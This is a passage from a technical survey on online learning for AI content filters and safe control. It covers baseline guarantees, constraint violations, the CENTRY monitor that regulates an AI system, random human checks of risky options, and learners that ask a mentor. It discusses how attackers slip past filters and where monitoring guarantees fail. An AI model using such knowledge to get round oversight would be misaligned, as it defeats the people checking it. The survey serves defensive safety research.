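Without coordination, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret here, even if the environment is oblivious and the policies all run Hedge. The learner's choices determine which rounds a policy learns from, and the resulting history can be unrepresentative. Suppose a filter handles 90 per cent of the first 5,000 requests and, after the traffic changes, only 10 per cent of the rest. It has then learned from 4,500 old requests, and 45,000 new ones must arrive before it has learned from as many of the new kind. If the learner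 had used the filter for every request, 5,000 new ones would have been enough. The learner observes only that the filter does badly and cannot detect that its own choices are the reason.

Singla and colleagues solve the problem by letting the learner withhold feedback, so that the chosen policy learns in some rounds and not in others. Their algorithm, LearnExp, has an expected regret of order

$$T^{1/(2-\beta)}$$

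in an oblivious environment, for a broad family of learning policies. The learner has to know β, or at least an upper limit that holds for the best policy.

A simple calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the learner uses every policy with probability at least q and passes on feedback so that each policy learns in each round with probability exactly q. Every policy then learns from an unbiased sample of all rounds, however often the learner uses it. Ignoring constants and the number of policies, forcing the learner to use every policy adds about qT to the regret. Each policy has learned from only qT rounds, which adds about $T(qT)^{\beta-1}$. The two amounts are equal when q is $T^{-(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)}$, and both are then $T^{1/(2-\beta)}$.

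For 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 100 if the policies never change and 464 if they run Hedge, ignoring constants. With β = 1, the policies may never improve, and the regret may be linear. With β = 1/2, q is about 0.046, so each policy learns from about 464 of the 10,000 rounds. Withholding the rest of the feedback keeps the policies' histories representative.

The other approach is to correct for the uneven sample. The learner gives each policy the probability with which it was chosen, and the policy divides its loss by that probability, as Exp3 does. Singla and colleagues point out that if the policies got their feedback directly from the environment, the methods of Maillard and Munos and of Agarwal and colleagues would still need to send them this probability, whereas withholding feedback takes a single bit per round. Maillard and Munos run Exp4 over policies that use Exp3 and obtain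 a regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the same as LearnExp for β = 1/2. Agarwal and colleagues, whose approach is called corralling, also prove that the problem can't be solved without some such coordination.

With full feedback, the company can avoid this difficulty by training every filter on every labelled request, so that a filter's history doesn't depend on how often the learner uses it. If the environment is oblivious, the learner's regret against any filter's best fixed threshold is then at most Hedge's regret bound of 83 plus that filter's own regret while it was learning.

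## Trusted baselines and changing safety constraints

The bounds so far treat all policies on the list alike. A company may have more reason to trust one of them, such as a regulator-approved filter it has used for years. It might accept losing 80 more than whichever filter turns out best, but not 80 more than the approved one. The aim is then almost constant regret against a trusted baseline, as in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*. One of the paper's examples is a content moderation system whose baseline is a strict filter that keeps a platform within the law during coordinated attacks.

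### Why Hedge can fall behind a trusted policy

Hedge gives no such protection. In the earlier example, where one filter never loses and three always lose 1, Hedge's regret with a fixed learning rate was about 42 over 10,000 requests. If the approved filter is the one that never loses, the company's total loss exceeds that filter's by this amount, and by about 416 over a million requests.

Giving the baseline a larger starting weight does not solve the problem. With a starting share of 99 per cent, the first term of Hedge's bound, $\ln(1/\pi_i)/\eta$, falls to 0.3, but the second, $\eta T/8$, is still 42. An attacker can make the learner incur nearly all of it. The attacker first makes the baseline lose for about 170 rounds, until one of its rivals has the same weight. The two filters then take turns losing, and Hedge always puts slightly more weight on the one that is about to lose. For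 the last 170 rounds, only the rival loses. Hedge's total loss ends up about 41 higher than the baseline's. A learning rate low enough to reduce the second term to 1 would raise the bound against the other filters to more than 7,000.

### Constant regret against a baseline

According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Eyal Even-Dar and co-authors sought in 2008 to combine low regret against the best policy with constant regret against a fixed mixture of policies, such as the average of them all. Each goal is easy by itself. For example, a learner that always gives every policy equal probability has no regret against the average.

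One of their methods, D-Prod, measures every loss relative to the baseline's. If b is the baseline, the learner updates the weight of policy i by

$$w_{i,t}=w_{i,t-1}\big(1+\eta(\ell_{b,t}-\ell_{i,t})\big)$$

and uses each policy with a probability proportional to its weight. A short argument shows why the regret against b stays constant:

1. The baseline's own factor is always 1, so its weight never changes. If the weights add up to 1 at the start and the baseline's share is $\pi_b$, the total can never fall below $\pi_b$.
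2. In each round, the total weight grows or shrinks by the factor $1+\eta(\ell_{b,t}-\hat\ell_t)$, where $\hat\ell_t$ is the learner's expected loss. The logarithm of this factor is at most $\eta(\ell_{b,t}-\hat\ell_t)$.
3. Adding up the rounds, $\ln\pi_b$ is at most −η times the regret against the baseline. That regret is therefore at most $\ln(1/\pi_b)/\eta$.

Hedge's proof has an extra term of $\eta^2/8$ in every round, which is absent here. If the baseline starts with a share of 1 − η, the regret against it is at most about 1, however long the run. A similar calculation bounds the regret against any other filter by $\ln((N-1)/\eta)/\eta+\eta T$. For four filters, 10,000 requests and η = 0.024, this is about 441, compared with 83 for Hedge. The company thus accepts a weaker guarantee against the other three filters in return for almost complete protection against falling behind the approved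 one.

### How COMPASS-Hedge works

Even-Dar and co-authors' other method starts close to the baseline and departs from it in phases. It needs to know in advance how much regret Hedge will have. COMPASS-Hedge, the algorithm in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, estimates that amount as it goes. In each round, it uses Hedge's probabilities with weight α and the baseline with weight 1 − α. It also keeps a regret budget B, which starts at 2, and it starts α at 1/B. After each round, it makes two checks, both counted from the start of the current phase:

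1. If Hedge has lost more than B above the best policy, the budget was too small. The algorithm doubles B as often as necessary, sets α back to 1/B and restarts Hedge.
2. Otherwise, if the baseline has lost more than 2B above the best policy, a new phase begins. The algorithm roughly doubles α, up to a maximum of 1, and restarts Hedge.

The second rule lets the learner take more risk only after it has gained enough to offset the added risk. During a phase, the learner can fall behind the baseline by at most α times Hedge's regret, or about αB. When the phase ends under the second rule, the baseline is more than 2B behind the best policy and Hedge is at most B behind. Hedge has therefore beaten the baseline by at least B, and the learner has gained about αB. Since α starts at 1/B and doubles, the gains from the first three phases are about 1, 2 and 4. The next phase can lose about 8, and the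 7 already gained cover all but 1 of that.

If the baseline always loses 1 and one other filter never loses, the first two phases last five rounds each. From round 11 the learner follows Hedge alone. Its total loss is about 7, while the baseline's is 10,000. When two filters are harder to tell apart, Hedge's regret is larger, the budget rises, and the learner stays near the baseline for longer.

The paper proves three bounds but gives only their order. The table shows their values for four filters if all hidden constants were 1.

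| Regret | Order | 10,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the baseline, in any environment | $\ln^2T$ | 85 | 191 |
| Against the best policy, worst case | $\sqrt{T\ln N}\,\ln^2T$ | 9,988 | 224,730 |
| Against the best policy, independent draws with a gap of 0.1 | $\ln N\,\ln^2T/\Delta$ | 1,176 | 2,646 |

The abstract describes the regret against the baseline as constant up to logarithmic factors, but at 10,000 decisions those factors alone come to 85, which is about the same as Hedge's regret bound against every filter. The worst-case bound is uninformative at that horizon. The authors attribute the logarithms to the search for the right budget and do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid them. An operator who needs only the baseline guarantee and a worst-case bound can already avoid them by fixing the budget at the known bound for Hedge or by using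 D-Prod.

The worst-case bound also assumes that the environment reacts only weakly to what the learner has done, though it may remember all of it. A policy's expected loss in round t may differ by at most some number $\varepsilon_t$ between any two histories that could have led up to that round, and over any stretch of τ rounds these numbers may sum to at most a constant times $\sqrt\tau$. If that constant is 1, the total over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per round. Attackers who concentrate on the filter they have been meeting would easily break this limit. If their reaction changes a filter's expected loss by 0.5 for 400 rounds, the total is 200, while the limit with the same constant is 20.

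The experiments used daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024 and an artificial game against an opponent that alternates between two modes of play. With a whole-market index fund as the baseline, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to the fund, while two versions of Hedge fell well behind. COMPASS-Hedge also kept up with Nvidia, the best single share in hindsight, better than they did. The market results cover only one period, in which nobody was adapting to the algorithm, so they are only weak evidence about filters under attack.

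All of this requires full feedback. Under bandit feedback, constant regret against one fixed policy forces linear regret against the others in the worst case, a result the paper takes from earlier work. To keep that regret constant, the learner can try other policies only a few times, so it may not notice when one of them improves. The blind stretches described earlier have the same cause.

### The floor moves with the baseline

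A baseline guarantee limits the learner's loss only relative to the baseline's, so if the baseline becomes unsafe, the guarantee allows the learner to become just as unsafe. Suppose the approved filter loses 0.02 per request for 5,000 requests, and attackers then find a way around it, so that it loses 0.5 per request for the next 5,000. Its total loss is 2,600, and a learner that also loses 2,600 has met the guarantee. The bound against the best policy helps only if some other filter on the list still works.

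The guarantee also applies to the running total, so a learner that is 400 ahead of the baseline halfway through may lose 400 more than the baseline in the second half. COMPASS-Hedge is designed to use its earlier gains in this way. The baseline's total is calculated from the requests that actually arrived, so the guarantee does not bound policy regret. Some work on bandits requires even less, only a fixed share of the baseline's reward, such as 95 per cent, so the permitted shortfall grows in proportion to T.

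### Adding up violations

A constraint sets a limit that does not depend on how well any baseline does. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which the learner exceeds the limit in round t. It is positive for a violation and negative when there is room to spare, which the literature calls slack. The simplest definition of cumulative violation is the plain sum,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t,$$

and an algorithm satisfies the constraint in the long run if this sum is sublinear.

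In the plain sum, slack on good days cancels violations on bad ones. Suppose the company allows at most 5 per cent of harmful requests to get through on any day. On 90 days none gets through, and each of those days adds −0.05 to the sum. On ten days half of them get through, and each of those days adds 0.45. The sum over the 100 days is zero. This would be reasonable for an energy budget, because energy saved on one day can be used on the next, but blocking every harmful request on one day doesn't undo the harm done on another.

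Summing only the positive parts, $\sum_t\max(g_t,0)$, stops negative values from cancelling positive ones and gives 4.5 in this example. But 90 days on which 10 per cent of harmful requests get through also give 4.5, and a company would probably want to treat the two records differently. Even a total of $\sqrt T$, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds, could come from 100 complete failures in a row. As with regret, only a limit on every short stretch, or on every round, rules this out.

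Most of the literature nevertheless bounds the plain sum of violations. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) trace this work to Mahdavi and colleagues, who in 2012 achieved regret of order $\sqrt T$ with a violation of order $T^{3/4}$ for a known, fixed constraint. By 2020, Yu and Neely had reduced the violation to a constant. When the constraints change over time, the known rate is $\sqrt T$ for both regret and violation.

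### Changing constraints under bandit feedback

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) considers a harder case, in which both the losses and the constraints change and the learner sees the loss and constraint only for the action it took. The environment is oblivious. The comparator may use a different mixture of actions in every round, but each mixture must satisfy that round's constraint.

The algorithm puts a price λ on violations. It runs a form of exponential weights on the loss plus λ times the violation, estimates the unseen values as Exp3 does, and keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. After each round, it changes the price to

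$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max(\lambda_t+\mu g_t,\,0),$$

where μ is a small step size. The price rises by at least $\mu g_t$ in every round, so the plain sum of violations can't exceed the final price divided by μ. If the price stays below a fixed limit and μ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the violation is of order $\sqrt T$.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that some fixed mixture of actions satisfies the constraint in every round with a margin of at least ρ. This keeps the penalty on violations bounded, because when the penalty gets high, the learner moves towards safe mixtures and the penalty falls again. If attackers can get past all four filters for a day, no such mixture exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

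The regret rates depend on the comparator's path length $P_T$ and on $V_T$, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any action's loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they are:

| What the learner knows | Regret: the smaller of | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| $P_T$ and $V_T$ | $\sqrt{P_TT}$ and $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Neither | $\sqrt{P_T}\,T^{2/3}$ and $V_T^{1/3}T^{7/9}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

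In this paper, a complete switch from one filter to another has a path length of 2. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring all constants, the first regret expression is then about 141 if the learner knows the path length and about 656 if it doesn't.

Those constants are very large. With the settings in the theorem, the violation bound for four actions is at least $13{,}500\sqrt T$, even in the most favourable case, where the margin ρ is 1. Since the violation cannot exceed T, the bound is uninformative until T passes 180 million. The theorem describes how violations grow over very long runs, but an operator could not use it to set a limit for a year of traffic.

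Si Salem's experiment used an artificial problem with 25 actions whose losses and constraints shifted by five places six times. The new algorithm had lower losses and violations than the only other algorithm tested, which models losses and constraints with a Gaussian process, a statistical method. Both algorithms used the best settings found by a search on this problem, and the new algorithm's settings differed from those in the theorem. An operator facing new attacks cannot search for the best settings beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for that operator.

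### Limits that hold in every round

If the learner knows before each round which actions are safe, it can avoid all violations. Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, prove this for sensors that share a wireless link. Each sensor's latest reading gets older until the link delivers a new one, and no reading may exceed its maximum age. Before dividing the link's capacity among the sensors, the controller sees the current ages and how much a given share would refresh each reading. If a reading has age A and the limit is D, the refresh must be at least (A + 1 − D)/A. For a reading at its limit of 5, this is 0.2.

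These requirements define the set of safe divisions for the round. The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. It starts from the division that it has learned to prefer.
2. It replaces this with the nearest safe division and applies that one.
3. It sees the loss and moves a small step from the division it applied, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

The second step prevents violations directly, and it does no harm to the regret bound. The safe set is convex, so moving to its nearest point never takes the learner further from any comparator inside the set. If one fixed division is safe throughout, the regret against it is at most $RG\sqrt T$, where R is the largest distance between two divisions and G limits how steeply the loss can change. If no fixed division is always safe, the comparator can be any sequence of safe ones, and the bound becomes

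$$RG\sqrt T+G\sqrt T\,P_T.$$

*Bandits in Flux* could not cover this second case, because it requires one mixture that is safe in every round.

Zhang and Mo simulated four sensors over 1,000 rounds, on a link designed to lure learners towards unsafe divisions.

| Method | Rounds with a missed deadline | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe division | 0% | 20,075 |
| Same learning rule without the safety step | 41.3% | 20,703 |
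| Running total of violations | 1.65% | 7,950 |
| Most urgent sensor first | 64.0% | 20,563 |
| Each sensor in turn | 63.6% | 20,674 |

The method that tracks a running total works much like the penalty on violations in *Bandits in Flux*. The running-total method had less than half the loss of the safe method but missed a deadline about once in 60 rounds. Which method is better depends on the consequences of a missed deadline. For a circuit breaker in a power grid, a single missed deadline may cause a failure.

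The guarantee requires at least one safe action in every round. Since the ages depend on earlier choices, those choices can leave the controller with no safe action. It then has to pick the least bad one, and the guarantee no longer holds. Small errors in applying an action can also cause missed deadlines, because the nearest safe division often lies on the edge of the safe set. In one simulation, an error of 0.005 led to missed deadlines in 47 per cent of rounds. Zhang and Mo show that a safety margin proportional to the error prevents this, if the resulting smaller safe set is not empty.

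A mixture can also be safe when none of its parts is. If two readings both have age 2 and a limit of 2, giving each sensor half the link keeps both within the limit, but giving the whole link to either sensor lets the other's reading reach age 3. A learner that tosses a coin to decide which sensor gets the whole link therefore misses a deadline every time. Likewise, if a company draws one of its four filters at random, every filter it might draw has to be safe in that round.

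With a finite list, the company can get the same effect by treating every filter that would break the current limit as a sleeping policy. Hedge's bound of 83 still holds against each filter over the rounds when that filter was allowed. The company can add an option that always satisfies the limit, such as passing the request to a human, so that at least one option is always allowed.

This works well for limits the company can check in advance, such as a rule that bans certain filters in one country. It doesn't work for harm itself, because if the company knew before answering which filters would let a harmful request through, it would already know the request was harmful and wouldn't need a filter.

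Sridharan and Yoo study a learner that must discover a safety constraint from noisy measurements. It uses only actions that are safe under every constraint consistent with its data, so more actions become available as the data rules constraints out. With high probability, the learner never violates the true constraint, and for linear constraints its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, where the previous best was $T^{2/3}$. But it needs some actions that are known to be safe from the start, and it has to learn enough about the others by using safe actions. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when it can't, no safe algorithm has sublinear regret. The requests may change from round to round, but the rule that determines which actions are safe for each request has to stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who invent new ways to make a safe action harmful.

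### A regulator that updates its own policy

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply online learning to regulating a whole AI system. A monitor records what the system receives and does, without access to its internal workings. From this record it estimates the risks from the system's data, hardware and model, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulation policy turns these ratings into interventions, such as switching off code execution or requiring human approval for high-risk decisions. The monitor keeps revising both its model of the system and the regulation policy.

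Each of the three risks has its own limit, and the main safety theorem bounds the probability that any of them exceeds its limit over the next T steps. It assumes that the monitor can estimate the probability of each violation with a small, known error, and that some intervention always keeps these estimates low enough. The probabilities of all violations then add up to at most δ. If δ is 5 per cent and the company divides it equally over three risks and 10,000 steps, each violation may have a probability of at most one in 600,000, and the estimation error must be smaller still. Establishing such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.8 million steps without a violation, and the framework assumes that nobody can observe the true risks directly.

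A second theorem covers unlimited time. It assumes that regulation reduces the squared excess over the limits by a fixed fraction per step, on average, apart from a small disturbance. If the fraction is 10 per cent and the disturbance is 0.001, the expected squared excess eventually falls to 0.01 or less, which corresponds to one rating being 0.1 above its limit. The theorem applies to the monitor's ratings, so if they are wrong, the true risk can be far above its limit while the ratings are within theirs.

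For the learning process, Banerjee and Raju say that their strongest rates rely on convex objectives, bounded gradients and an environment that is stationary or changes slowly. The bound for changing comparators in Zhang and Mo shows how slow the change has to be for a regulator that learns by gradient steps of the usual size, of order $1/\sqrt T$. Dividing it by T gives an average regret of at most

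$$\frac{RG}{\sqrt T}+\frac{G\,P_T}{\sqrt T}.$$

The first term always vanishes as T grows. The second vanishes only if $P_T$, here the total drift of the best regulation policy, grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. If the best policy drifts by 0.001 per step, the total drift after 10,000 steps is 10 and the second term is 0.1G. After a million steps the drift is 1,000 and the term is G, so the guarantee gets worse the longer the regulator runs. If the step size were adjusted to the drift, $P_T$ would only need to grow more slowly than T, but steady drift would still violate that condition.

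The convexity assumption is also doubtful for a regulator built from neural networks, and Banerjee and Raju warn against assuming it in that case. The contributions they list include a model, a method of regulation and a set of theorems, but no test on data, and they call their demonstration an "illustrative example". They say that anyone deploying such a regulator would first have to establish that its estimates are calibrated and that its interventions reduce the risk.

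## Catastrophic and irreversible losses

Until now, a harmful answer has counted as a loss of 1. Suppose the company decides that the worst answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, cost 1,000,000. Hedge's regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, M, so it becomes

$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For four filters and 10,000 decisions, the bound rises from 83 to 83 million, which allows 83 more catastrophes than the best filter had. The number allowed grows with the length of the run, reaching 833 extra catastrophes over a million decisions. The bound is below one extra catastrophe only for a single decision.

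The small-loss bound is much better if one filter never causes a catastrophe. Even if that filter loses 1 in each of the 10,000 rounds through ordinary mistakes, the regret is at most about 1.55 million, or one and a half catastrophes. But no learner can guarantee regret much below one catastrophe, even with full feedback. Suppose that in each of the first three rounds, one of the filters that still work, picked at random, starts to fail catastrophically and keeps failing. The learner can't tell which filter will fail next, so its chance of a catastrophe is at least 1/4 in round 1, 1/3 in round 2 and 1/2 in round 3, which adds up to an expected 1.08 catastrophes.

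Regret also adds up losses, so good results can offset a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000,000, a learner can make up for it by losing 1 less on each of a million other decisions. But if the catastrophe closes the company or kills somebody, there may be no other decisions, or none that compensate. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. His low-stakes setting assumes that such events don't occur. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah doubts that developers need to explicitly aim to avoid catastrophes, since even a weak system that accepts correction would know enough to avoid them in practice. He may be right about some systems, but his prediction about their behaviour doesn't provide a bound.

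When a catastrophe ends the run, what matters is the chance of surviving all T decisions, which is $(1-q)^T$ if each decision carries a risk q. At a risk of 0.001 per decision, the chance of surviving 10,000 decisions is about one in 22,000. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, the company needs an average risk of about one in a million per decision. Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal, since a total risk of $\sqrt T$ would still mean 100 expected catastrophes in 10,000 decisions. The total risk has to go to zero as T grows, which the literature calls subconstant regret.

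### Capping the loss and checking at random

One proposal lets the learner examine dangerous options without using them. *Online Learning 2*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives the system an exploration phase in which it may select catastrophic options because they are simulated or because human overseers only evaluate them. Deployment comes afterwards. An extension of the model mixes the two phases and lets an opponent choose the losses as the run goes on. Each round works like this:

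1. The learner sets probabilities for its K options with Exp3.
2. The opponent gives each option an ordinary reward R between 0 and 1 and a probability C of catastrophe. The learner then draws an option.
3. With probability b, the learner only checks the option. It then sees R and C but earns nothing in that round. Otherwise it uses the option and sees nothing.

An option is worth $R-C/\tau$, where τ is the risk tolerance. If a catastrophe costs 1,000,000, τ is one in a million, and it could be far smaller. Exp3's regret would grow in proportion to 1/τ, so the learner works with a capped version instead:

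$$S=R-\min\!\left(\frac C\tau,\ z\right).$$

The cap z would be dangerous if the learner ever used an option whose true penalty exceeds it, but the checks prevent this. Ideally, the learner would check an option with probability $C/(z\tau)$, or always if that number is above 1. It doesn't know C beforehand, so it uses the model to estimate this rate, and the estimate is never too low. It then checks at the estimated rate or a minimum rate γ, whichever is higher. An option whose penalty reaches the cap therefore never goes live, and for all other options the capped penalty equals the true one.

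The suggested settings are $z=T^{1/6}$ and $\gamma=T^{-1/6}$, or about 4.6 and 0.22 for 10,000 decisions. With perfect estimates, the learner would check options with a risk of one in a million 22 per cent of the time, those with a risk of three in a million 65 per cent of the time, and those above 4.6 in a million every time.

The regret and the number of checks are then both of order $\sqrt{K\ln K}\;T^{5/6}$ with high probability, for any risk tolerance. For 10,000 decisions, $T^{5/6}$ is about 2,154, so the learner checks at least a fifth of them. The regret bound has no practical value at this horizon, because Exp3's part of it alone is about 16,200 for four options, which is more than the number of decisions.

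The checks alone still give the learner some protection. No decision goes live with a risk above 4.6 in a million, so the total risk over 10,000 decisions is at most 4.6 per cent, even if Exp3 has learned nothing. This protection depends entirely on the risk estimates. If the estimate for one new kind of attack is too low, the learner may use a disastrous option without checking it.

The company would struggle to produce such estimates. Confirming such a low risk would take millions of trials without a catastrophe, and a new attack has not been tried before. The company could set every estimate very high, but then the learner would check nearly everything. The theorem assumes that the estimates add up to at most H times the ideal rates, and H multiplies the limit on checks. With H = 10, that limit is below the total number of decisions only once T exceeds a million. The checks also have to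 reveal C itself. Human reviewers can often tell that an answer is dangerous, but they can hardly tell whether its risk is one or five in a million.

The model also requires one option that never risks a catastrophe. Such an option is always worth at least zero, so a learner with low regret can't keep choosing options with large penalties, and this limits the number of checks. For a chatbot, refusing every request might be such an option. The strict filter is not, because it lets through any harmful request that scores below 0.3. A self-driving car in traffic has no such option, because even stopping can be dangerous.

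### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the risk estimates and let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In each round the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ determines the action, and the learner sees what that action is. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of surviving the whole run, and regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the learner's:

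$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The learner never sees a payoff, because people observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Its only information comes from the mentor's answers, so it has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that for any two inputs x and x′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

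If the learner faces x and copies what the mentor did for x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. This is called local generalization.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor certainly would.

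For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, that range is divided into 1,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, the other action has no risk at the edges of its section and a risk of 1 in 2,000 in the middle, or 1 in 4,000 on average. The learner can't use an answer about one section to predict which action is safe in another. If it asks 100 questions in 10,000 decisions, it leaves at least 900 sections unexplored and picks the wrong action about 4,500 times. Each wrong action adds very little risk, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about 32 per cent. With a million decisions, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the chance is about one in 77,000.

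In the example, the mentor's policy could be any of $2^{1000}$ combinations, and the proof needs more and more combinations as T grows. A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is easier to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. Every finite list of policies meets this condition, because the method of striking out policies that err makes at most $\log_2N$ mistakes, or two for four filters. A finite VC dimension, another measure of a class's flexibility, is also enough if no opponent can concentrate the inputs on a few points.

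The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Hedge runs over the policies and proposes an action. It updates its weights only in rounds picked at random, when the learner asks the mentor.
2. The learner looks through its stored inputs for the nearest one on which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If even that one is too far away, the learner asks, follows the mentor's answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

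Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the mentor, and the distance test limits the risk that each departure adds, so the total added risk is at most the product of these two limits. If inputs are points in n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues obtain a regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ with about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions, up to logarithmic factors. Both the regret and the share of decisions on which the learner asks go to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge can run directly on a finite class, but for an infinite class it needs a finite list of policies that approximates the class.

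For a short list, a simpler rule does even better. The company keeps every filter that has agreed with all of the mentor's answers so far and asks the mentor only when the remaining filters disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one filter. With four filters, the company asks at most three questions and never acts differently from the mentor. This holds without any assumption about similar inputs.

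Both methods require the mentor's policy to be on the list. The decisions of a human moderator who reads each request will rarely match exactly those produced by any one of the four thresholds, so the simpler rule may eliminate every filter. The company would need a much richer class of policies and a description of each request that captures what the moderator looks at, since two requests with the same risk score can be for very different things.

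### When damage carries over

*Avoiding Catastrophe* scores the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't count mistakes that do no immediate harm but lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) covers these mistakes with a Markov decision process in which some states can never be left and nobody resets the system. The learner also has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

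They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trial and error is useless here, as it was in the earlier proof that a first choice can fix all later losses. As in policy regret, the comparator therefore gets its own history. Regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the learner:

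$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $s^m_t$ and $s_t$ are the states that the mentor and the learner reach, $a_t$ is the learner's action, and r is a reward between 0 and 1. If the mentor picks the good action and the learner picks the bad one, the regret can reach T − 1.

The proof converts a learner for easy problems into one for irreversible problems in three steps. Take four policies, a million decisions, states described by one number, and L = 1:

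1. A learner that sees every answer of the mentor makes at most two mistakes. If it asks in only about 31,600 randomly chosen rounds, or one in 32, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 63.
2. The learner also asks whenever it has no suitable stored answer within a distance of 0.001. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk, which makes 0.063 in total.
3. This "risk" now measures how far the learner's action changes the probabilities of the next state from what the mentor's action would have given. A change of state can cost at most 1 in each later round. The total regret is therefore at most 0.063 times a million, plus the 63 mistakes themselves, or about 63,300.

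That is 0.063 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the same calculation gives 0.2 per decision, so even in this simple case the guarantee is tight only over a long run. The last step works because the learner never uses rewards, so it behaves the same way under every possible payoff function. The bound on risk therefore holds for all of these functions at once, including those that describe the changes of state.

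Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also give new rates for the earlier problem, in which the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. The table compares the two papers for a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Extra risk" is the learner's total risk minus the mentor's.

| Dimensions n | 2024: extra risk, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | 2024: questions, $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | 2025: extra risk, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | 2025: questions, $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
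|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 250,000 | 0.100 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

The newer algorithm asks the mentor fewer questions and takes slightly more risk. With irreversible dynamics, its total regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$, so the regret per decision shrinks at the same rate as the extra risk. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for a comparable problem in which every error is recoverable. Irreversible errors therefore need not slow learning, as measured by this exponent, when a mentor is available.

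The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle. Describing a chatbot request well might take hundreds of numbers. With 100 dimensions, the newer rate is about 930,000 questions in a million decisions, because the learner has to cover the whole space with answers. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the learner with a set of the mentor's past decisions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it assumes the learner can measure distances between states perfectly.

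For a safety filter, the distance assumption is probably the weakest point. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a good description of the X-rays must place them far apart. An attacker looks for such jumps, where a small change turns a harmless-looking request into a dangerous one. If the learner's distance measure doesn't reflect the change, the learner treats the request as familiar and doesn't ask for help.

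### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for a learner that can ask for help in an environment with traps. A trap is a state that makes linear regret unavoidable once the learner enters it. Kosoy notes that many algorithms with good regret bounds explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. Those bounds hold because the analyses assume there are no traps, or because they take past disasters as given when comparing policies.

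In Kosoy's model, the learner can hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. The learner has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy under it.
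2. Before each action, it asks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis that remains. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the learner takes it. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every round and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

In this model, unlike the mentor models, the learner can come to perform much better than its advisor. An advisor who picks at random among safe actions gets little reward, but the learner can use those choices to learn which actions are safe and then choose the best one itself.

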